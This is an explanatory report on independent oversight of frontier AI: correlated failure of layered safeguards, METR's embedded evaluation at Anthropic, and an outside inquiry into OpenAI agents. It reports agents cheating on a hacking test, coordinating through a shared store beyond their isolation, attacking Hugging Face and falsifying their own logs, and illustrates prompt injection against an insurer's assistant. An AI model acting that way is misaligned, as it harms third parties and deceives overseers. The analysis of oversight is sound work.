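# Which AI safeguards could outsiders own independently of the developer

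## What it means for an outsider to own a safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure for preventing, detecting or stopping harm from an artificial-intelligence system, such as a test before release, a rule about what customers may use the system for, or a filter on its answers. Companies usually combine several safeguards in layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. With the most capable general-purpose models, one company normally trains the model, chooses the layers, pays for them, runs them and decides whether they worked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in testing, frontier developers (the companies that train such models) largely control what a test covers, who carries it out, who pays, what the public hears and how the results are interpreted.

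Kalkar and colleagues also list several changes in 2026 that brought outsiders in. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, California created an official designation for independent verifiers, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An outsider fully owns a safeguard when it sets the standard, runs the safeguard and can act on the result without the developer's consent. An arrangement can involve outsiders and be called independent but still fall well short of that.

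### How layers fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an AI assistant at an Indian insurer. A claims officer asks it whether a household policy covers water damage from a burst water heater. Suppose a user instead types an instruction to ignore the policy wording and approve the claim. The model's developer has trained it to refuse such instructions. A classifier, which is a model that flags or blocks text it classifies as harmful, also checks the question before it reaches the assistant, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. Darapaneni and colleagues assume, for illustration, that these three layers have success rates of 60%, 70% and 50%. If the layers fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of attempts get past all three, compared with 40% for the model alone.

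That result depends on which text each layer checks. If the instruction is in a claims note that the assistant looks up by itself, the classifier on the question hardly helps, because it never checks the note. In the same illustrative model, 80% of these attacks get past the assistant alone, and 76% still do with the classifier added. The filter on the answer lowers the figure to 42%. A different design, in which a separate model that can't take actions itself reads the note and passes on only a summary, lowers it to 4.2%.

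Even these figures assume independence, and Darapaneni and colleagues explain why that assumption often fails. If the insurer uses a second model from the same provider to judge the first one's answers, text that causes one to make a mistake will tend to do the same to the other. A question in Telugu typed in Latin letters may get past both classifiers because neither can parse it.

A company can produce the same effect without shared software. Suppose its researchers wrongly believe that a new model cannot write working attack code. The test team then spends few hours on hacking, nobody tunes the filter to catch it, and the staff who monitor use look for other things. Counting the decision to release, four layers have failed because of one belief. Pressure to meet a launch date could do much the same. A single incentive, false belief or shared tool that makes several layers fail is called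 a common cause.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Let q1 and q2 be the chances that each of two layers misses a harmful case. If the layers fail independently, the chance that both miss is q1 × q2. If a common cause defeats both layers with probability c, the chance becomes

c + (1 − c) × q1 × q2

where q1 and q2 now stand for the failure rates when the common cause is absent. The formula comes from Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, who writes about the protection of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and who offers it as an illustration and not as a general law of reliability.

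If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and fail independently, 1% of cases get past both. If a common cause instead makes both layers miss the same 5% of cases (c = 0.05), each layer must independently miss 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.26%, of the remaining cases for its total to stay at 10%. The share that gets past both is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526², or about 5.3%. Joint failure is about five times as common, but testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each still misses 10%.

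Reliability engineers describe this dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. If each layer still has a 10% miss rate, the joint miss rate varies with the beta factor as follows.

| Share of each layer's misses due to the common cause | Cases that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
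| All | 10.0% |

The worked example is a bad case by hardware standards. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with larger values where components share an environment, a design or maintenance, and treats 50% as a stress scenario. The layers inside an AI company share management, a budget and often a model, which suggests a value above the bottom of the typical range, though this is a judgement. Even in established engineering fields, analysts generally know a good deal about how often a component fails and very little about the common-cause part, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013).

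The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and it suggests that an independent outside layer can reduce joint misses more than the company's own improvements. The pair of layers described earlier jointly miss 5.3% of cases. If the company halves the misses unique to each layer, that figure only falls to 5.1%. Adding a third layer of the same quality, exposed to the same common cause, lowers it to 5.0%. If the company instead adds an outside layer that the common cause does not affect, and that layer misses 10% of cases, the joint figure falls to about 0.5%. Even a poor outside layer that misses half of cases would lower it to 2.6%.

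Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. To see which is closer to the truth, they compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. The cheap methods that fit today's training process shared almost all their weaknesses. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses would raise a developer's costs or reduce performance, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies in a race would accept that. If they are right, competition pushes companies towards the methods that fail together.

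They stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it leaves out safety evaluations and the institutions around a model, so it doesn't show how far a change of owner reduces correlation. It does support giving priority to a safeguard with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that duplicates the rest. Nuclear power offers a precedent for moving from techniques to institutions. *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), by a safety group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), applies the idea of layered protection from reactor design to organisations. The plant's operator has primary responsibility for safety, and the regulator is responsible for overseeing it. According to the IAEA, other stakeholders help to make sure that both do their jobs.

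### Seven questions about ownership

An outsider can control some parts of a safeguard without controlling others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates the authority to decide what an evaluation tests from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it runs on. Its leading example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the institutes leading the exercise ran the tasks and scored them with their own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice its errors had the least control over it. Canada has no documented record of running models in these exercises either, so poverty does not fully explain the division of work.

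Seven questions bring out the parts that matter for a safeguard against a developer's errors:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who operates the safeguard?
3. Who pays for it?
4. Who chooses the owner, and who can dismiss it?
5. What can the owner see without asking permission?
6. What can the owner stop?
7. What can the owner publish?

The answers can differ. The table applies the questions to three safeguards: the refusal training that a developer gives its own model, a benchmark called Uhura, and the control that determines which claim files the insurer's assistant may open for each officer. Uhura comes from Masakhane, an African research community, whose members used it to test OpenAI and Anthropic models in African languages.

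| Question | Refusal training | Uhura benchmark | Insurer's file control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Developer | Masakhane's researchers, who translated English tests | Insurer |
| Operation | Developer | The researchers, through the developers' paid interfaces | Insurer |
| Money | Developer | OpenAI in part, through free credits | Insurer |
| Choice and dismissal | Developer | The researchers chose the task; renewal of credits is uncertain | Insurer |
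| Sight without permission | The whole model | Answers to the test questions | Its own files and access rules |
| Power to stop | A harmful answer | Nothing | The opening of a file |
| Publication | At the developer's discretion | The researchers' results | At the insurer's discretion |

Uhura sets its standard independently of developers but largely depends on them for money and for what it can see. Adan and colleagues add that several of its authors had ties to a model provider, which no formal description of the project would show. They rate its independence as partial, as they do for every African project in their sample that designed and ran its own tests on resources it did not fully control. Only two of their twelve projects rated high, and both controlled the design and the resources. This finding is weakened by the fact that Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat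 tests as part of independence, so some of the link between control and independence follows from their definition.

The insurer's file control is independent of the model developer on nearly every count, but it does very little. It stops an officer who may read claim 4471 from reading claim 4472, and it doesn't affect what the same model does for anyone else. The seven questions measure who controls a safeguard, not how much protection it gives, and a full assessment of any candidate needs to cover both.

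### Safeguards that act and safeguards that inform

The sixth question, about what the owner can stop, deserves more weight than the rest. A classifier that blocks an answer acts on the world directly, as does a cloud company that refuses service or an authority that withholds the approval a product needs to go on sale. A tester, reviewer or report writer only informs. Sakharov draws this line at the accelerator between an alarm, which alerts people that something needs attention, and an interlock, which changes what the machine can do next.

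Information prevents harm only if, before the harm occurs, the tester finds the problem, the finding reaches someone with the power to act, and that person believes it and accepts the cost of acting on it. If a test finds 90% of dangerous faults and the company acts on half of what it learns, the test prevents harm from only 45% of the faults. The ignored findings are also unlikely to be a random half. A company has most reason to discount a warning when a delay would cost it most, which is also when the same pressure on its internal safeguards is strongest.

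A good finding can be useless simply because it arrives too late. Sakharov adds up the time a protective system needs to detect a fault, decide, send the signal and respond, and compares the sum with the time left before damage. For an outside tester, the equivalent sum includes the time for testing, drafting the report, any negotiation over what it may contain, and the meeting where somebody decides. None of the benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to models before release, so the projects' evidence arrived after the developers had made their decisions.

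Outsiders who all report to the same decision-maker also share a single point of failure. At the accelerator, different monitors may detect a fault by different physical signs but still depend on the same equipment to remove the beam. If that equipment fails, the variety of monitors doesn't help. Similarly, having five evaluators report to one chief executive makes it less likely that a fault will be missed, but the chief executive can still decide to release the model.

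Requiring an outsider's approval has the advantage of blocking a launch by default. The accelerator's beam is similarly allowed to run only while every required permit is in place, so it stops if a monitor stops sending a signal. A developer that shuts out a body whose approval it needs has to delay the launch, whereas if it shuts out a body that only writes reports, the launch goes ahead with less known about it.

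Blocking also has drawbacks. In the insurer's illustrative model, the classifiers on questions and answers stop 4.9% of legitimate requests. An outsider who can halt a release but loses nothing from a needless delay might halt too many. Developers have reason to prefer that outsiders inform rather than block, partly because of these drawbacks and partly for less creditable motives. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes outside assessments as a way to inform, saying they can confirm claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise, where appropriate.

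Information can do more than advise the developer if it reaches someone else who can act on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for open reporting partly because regulators and policymakers use such reports to compare systems and make decisions about deployment and oversight. A regulator can refuse approval because of a public finding, or a large customer can refuse the product, even if the developer might prefer to ignore the finding. If no one else can act on it, publication only puts pressure on the developer's reputation, which may or may not be enough.

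### Access, information and funding

An outside layer adds much protection only if it doesn't fail from the same cause as the company's own layers. In the earlier example, an outsider that missed 10% of cases cut the joint failure rate from 5.3% to 0.5%. If whatever defeats the company's layers also defeats this outsider half the time, the rate goes back up to about 2.8%. Depending on the developer for access, information or funding can expose an outsider to that common cause.

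Access is the ability to reach the model, the records and the staff. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily and have a strong influence over the contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An assessor who wants to see the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy the developer, even without a threat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the parties settle access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to narrow them when the evaluator finds something worrying. That helps if someone can enforce the agreement. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make final, binding decisions. They would also let an evaluator conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding material.

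Outsiders also depend on the developer for information. Even an evaluator with access to the developer's offices and systems may not know where to look, because only the developer knows at first hand how it trained the model or what worried its staff. An evaluator who works from the developer's account can unknowingly repeat the developer's mistakes. Government auditors can face a similar problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's Auditor General asked for the data, the agency could not provide it completely or on time, and the audits suffered. Evaluators can also share developers' beliefs without relying on their documents, since Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and that people in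 both groups often think alike about AI risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that similar models tend to overlook the same faults, so an outsider who uses the developer's model to run its checks may share the developer's blind spots.

Funding raises the most familiar worry, that an evaluator will go easy on a client who can take its business elsewhere. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, philanthropy has paid for some of the work but is too unpredictable and too small to sustain it. The plan is for frontier developers to pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. If someone other than the developers distributed the money, the fund could stop any one developer from choosing a lenient assessor or withholding money from a strict one. The developers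 together would still decide how much there was to spend, and pooling their money would not remove incentives they all share, such as the pressure to release quickly.

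## Evaluators working inside Anthropic: METR and Accenture

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In 2025 it began reviewing risk assessments that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written about its own products. By October 2026 six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and company laptops connected to its internal systems.

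Two arrangements from 2026 are easy to confuse. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before METR published the results. On 15 October, while that study was still under way, Anthropic announced a team of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic can redact much less from that team's reports. The heavy redactions that drew attention in November come from the earlier study, so they are weak evidence about how the embedded team will fare.

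### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of its draft, so METR could judge both whether the argument held and what information the redactions would keep from the public. Both organisations revised their texts as a result.

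In March 2026 METR reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) credits Anthropic with presenting most of its evidence clearly, and identifies where more analysis would have helped. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions. METR expected the public report to change to resemble the revision, and promised to update its review if further edits affected its opinion. In the second review, METR (2026) supplemented Anthropic's evidence with its own measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 can complete, and with early results from tests it hadn't released.

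METR was harsher in May, when it examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people rarely answer such questions accurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

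METR therefore judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests after the model's release supported it and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. This is a small example of what an outside layer can add, since METR had evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's survey being sound. METR also wrote an updated review that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Even with those corrections, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the report fails to support its conclusion.

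### Eleven weeks of high access

METR had accused Anthropic of missing the possibility that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before a company's tests and filters are ready for them, if AI substantially speeds up AI development. The study that began in August examined this possibility.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. Anthropic also shared results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls this kind of study a "high-access assessment".

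METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The other estimates vary a good deal.

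| Quantity | Multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the rate of improvement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
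| Staff members' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI | About 12 |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal rate had been 12 points a year, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate improvement on other tasks.

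METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company as much.

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the earlier 1.7 because inside access let METR include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. But the difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either, so METR's independent confirmation of the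 acceleration matters more than the increase.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

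METR depended on Anthropic in several ways. Anthropic had designed the index, provided the internal data and chose which non-public records to share. It also gave METR free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models, and METR spent most of them on data analysis. METR was therefore presumably using Anthropic's models to study Anthropic, which could lead both to make the same errors. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that METR did not simply adopt Anthropic's beliefs, but it still relied on Anthropic's data.

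### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also freely state its broadest conclusions about risk.

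METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to METR, the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can see roughly what is missing, but they still can't assess it. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secrets Anthropic wanted to protect.

The redactions are a greater loss because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. There were also some disagreements within METR's team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Other analysts might have reached a different estimate from the same data, but the redactions prevent them from trying. METR acknowledged that the public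 has to rely on its judgement more than METR considers ideal.

METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back within twelve months. Its view changed during the study, and it warned that it may have missed something. Outside specialists could have helped most with this question, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the answer, as thezvi notes.

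Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still assessing the pros and cons.

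His argument is reasonable for research methods that a competitor could copy. It is less convincing for the size of the effect, and NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to control what investors and competitors learned, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month in what could be the largest offering ever. A redaction can serve both safety and profit, and readers can't tell which was the reason for a particular one. The kind of arbitrator Kalkar and colleagues propose could read the full text in confidence and rule on each redaction, but Anthropic made the final decisions on this report.

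### Two versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published a second document about Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which shows more directly what inside access can achieve. Anthropic had released the risk report in August, and METR's reviewers had read a private version as well as the public one.

Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered an overall acceleration above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration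 of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

The public statement was arithmetically defensible because 1.97 is below 2, but it gave readers the impression that Anthropic was some way short of a threshold it had almost reached and might have crossed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that comparison without the private version.

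METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in remarks that thezvi quotes. She said that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

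In May, METR accepted the conclusion about risk but complained that the evidence was too thin. By November it had seen much richer evidence, and its complaint was about how Anthropic had summarised that evidence for the public. Access helped METR find a more specific fault, but its correction came out about twelve weeks after the August report. If the pace of progress had really doubled, Anthropic's models improved in those weeks by as much as they once would have in 24.

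### What Anthropic changed

Most of the known changes are to documents. Anthropic revised its 2025 pilot report and its Opus 4.6 sabotage report during METR's reviews, and METR expected it to correct the February Risk Report as well.

Two later changes match criticisms METR made in May. METR had asked for indicators that would reveal a trend earlier, and the private August report contained them. METR had also complained that Anthropic was overlooking acceleration short of full automation, and by August Anthropic was measuring that acceleration against a factor of 2. Anthropic may have made these changes in response to METR, but its staff were also using AI far more, which gave it a separate reason to make them. METR's advice about surveys had less visible effect. METR had recommended larger samples, better framing and finer answer options, but some of the evidence it received in the autumn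 still came from informal Slack polls.

The reviews came too late to affect some decisions. METR published its May review after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and its judgement on the July models appeared in November. None of the changes on record is a delayed or cancelled release. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on the speed of progress inside Anthropic, where the company stood against its safety policy, and new safety and security measures. Anthropic would therefore decide for itself whether it had crossed its threshold, and METR could publicly disagree but could not overrule it.

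### The embedded team and the dispute over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in a 12 September essay that also urged AI companies to slow down. He named METR as a suitable choice. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would give evaluators similar access.

The parties then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. A follow-up, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, explains that this is hard to settle because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be necessary for judging a model's risks. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

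METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication of its assessments and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk-assessment teams. It also gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the content. METR replied that its report would openly describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

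The news reports differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA says METR may not see them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, lists them as examples of what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR can object to a redaction, but it may never learn that a record it couldn't open was important.

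If the categories are that narrow, Anthropic should find it harder to repeat the November redactions. Much of the evidence about how AI speeds up research falls outside architecture, which is the internal design of a model. A lot depends on how the contract defines the categories, and the embedded team's reports will show how narrow they are better than the announcement does.

Anthropic is also creating three levels of access for evaluators.

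| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic could block publication if it disliked the result, so the arrangement is closer to expert advice than to outside ownership. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

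### Donations, free model use and direct payment

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its work. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. The free tokens are worth money, and without them METR would have to find other funding for some of its research. Its dependence on access is probably more important, since an evaluator can't buy access to unreleased models elsewhere. Critics have also questioned METR's social and professional ties to Anthropic.

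Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, has a different relationship with Anthropic, which will pay for its work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Faculty's work will include evaluating the models and red-teaming them, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least US$1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

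On 18 September, the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum standard would exclude evaluators that frontier developers own or govern, that do other significant business with those developers, or that receive any reward that depends on their findings.

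METR appears to pass, since donors fund it and there is no report that Anthropic makes tokens conditional on a result. Faculty's fee doesn't disqualify it, because the letter allows payment that does not depend on the findings. But Faculty's parent company, Accenture, is Anthropic's commercial partner, so a harsh report by Faculty could endanger income in other parts of Accenture. If that business is significant, Faculty fails the condition about other business even with a perfectly drafted evaluation contract. Faculty could still be useful, because its large paid team can run many tests that six METR employees can't. Anthropic would have good reason to want that work even if nobody treated Faculty as independent.

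These minimum conditions don't cover who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a developer could pick a lenient one without paying for a particular finding. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, keeps resident examiners at the biggest of them. The seven ownership questions show where the comparison holds.

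| Question | OCC examiners | METR's August study | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Law and the regulator's rules | METR's questions, with Anthropic's risk thresholds | METR's assessments of risks, incidents and practices |
| Operation | OCC staff | METR staff | METR staff |
| Money | Compulsory fees from banks | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | METR's donors, with offices and equipment from Anthropic |
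| Choice and dismissal | The government | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic chose METR |
| Sight without permission | The bank's affairs in general, by legal right | What Anthropic agreed to share | Most of what risk teams see, by agreement |
| Power to stop | The OCC can order an end to unsafe practices | None | None |
| Publication | Examination reports stay confidential | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | No veto, and narrow redactions |

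The arrangements are most alike in daily work. An examiner or evaluator who works on site can follow up an odd remark, see a draft before lawyers have edited it, and notice when practice differs from policy. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Staff numbers are a weaker point. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs observes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His concern is sensible, although his company sells security services, so he is not a neutral judge of how much checking is enough. Still, if all six work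 full time, they will match the total hours of METR's August study in about five weeks.

Banks pay for the OCC, but a bank can't switch to a more lenient regulator without giving up its national charter. An examiner can therefore be independent of a company that pays it, as long as the company can't choose the examiner or set the price. METR, by contrast, doesn't take Anthropic's money but needs Anthropic's continued consent to work inside the company.

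METR is freer than a bank examiner to tell the public what it finds. But examiners' reports can be effective while confidential, because their agency has the legal power to act on them. METR can only inform, so redactions weaken its work more than confidentiality weakens an examiner's. In November the public learned METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it, and only Anthropic had both the full report and the power to slow its own research.

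## The outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An investigation after an incident can protect against the next one. If a developer misunderstands why its model misbehaved, it may build its new filters, tests and monitoring on the same mistake. Outside investigators can correct the mistake if they see enough of the records to contradict the developer's account. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

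### The break-in and the invitation

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a short code as proof. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be completed that way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

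Later that month METR proposed a way for outsiders to investigate such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation, including the causes in a model's training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was under contract to METR.

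Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. The credits come to about $22,000 per investigator per day on site, which suggests they left much of the reading to AI.

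### How the records grew

OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to its author. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

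For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time OpenAI had run a simple search for every agent that used the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and matched 99 to agents in the new set, though six of the matches were less certain.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit, when they had the extra records, that some agents had falsified their own logs, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. They found this in about 7% of transcripts, always in small trials. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. But the investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, and they had no way to insist when OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long.

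### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

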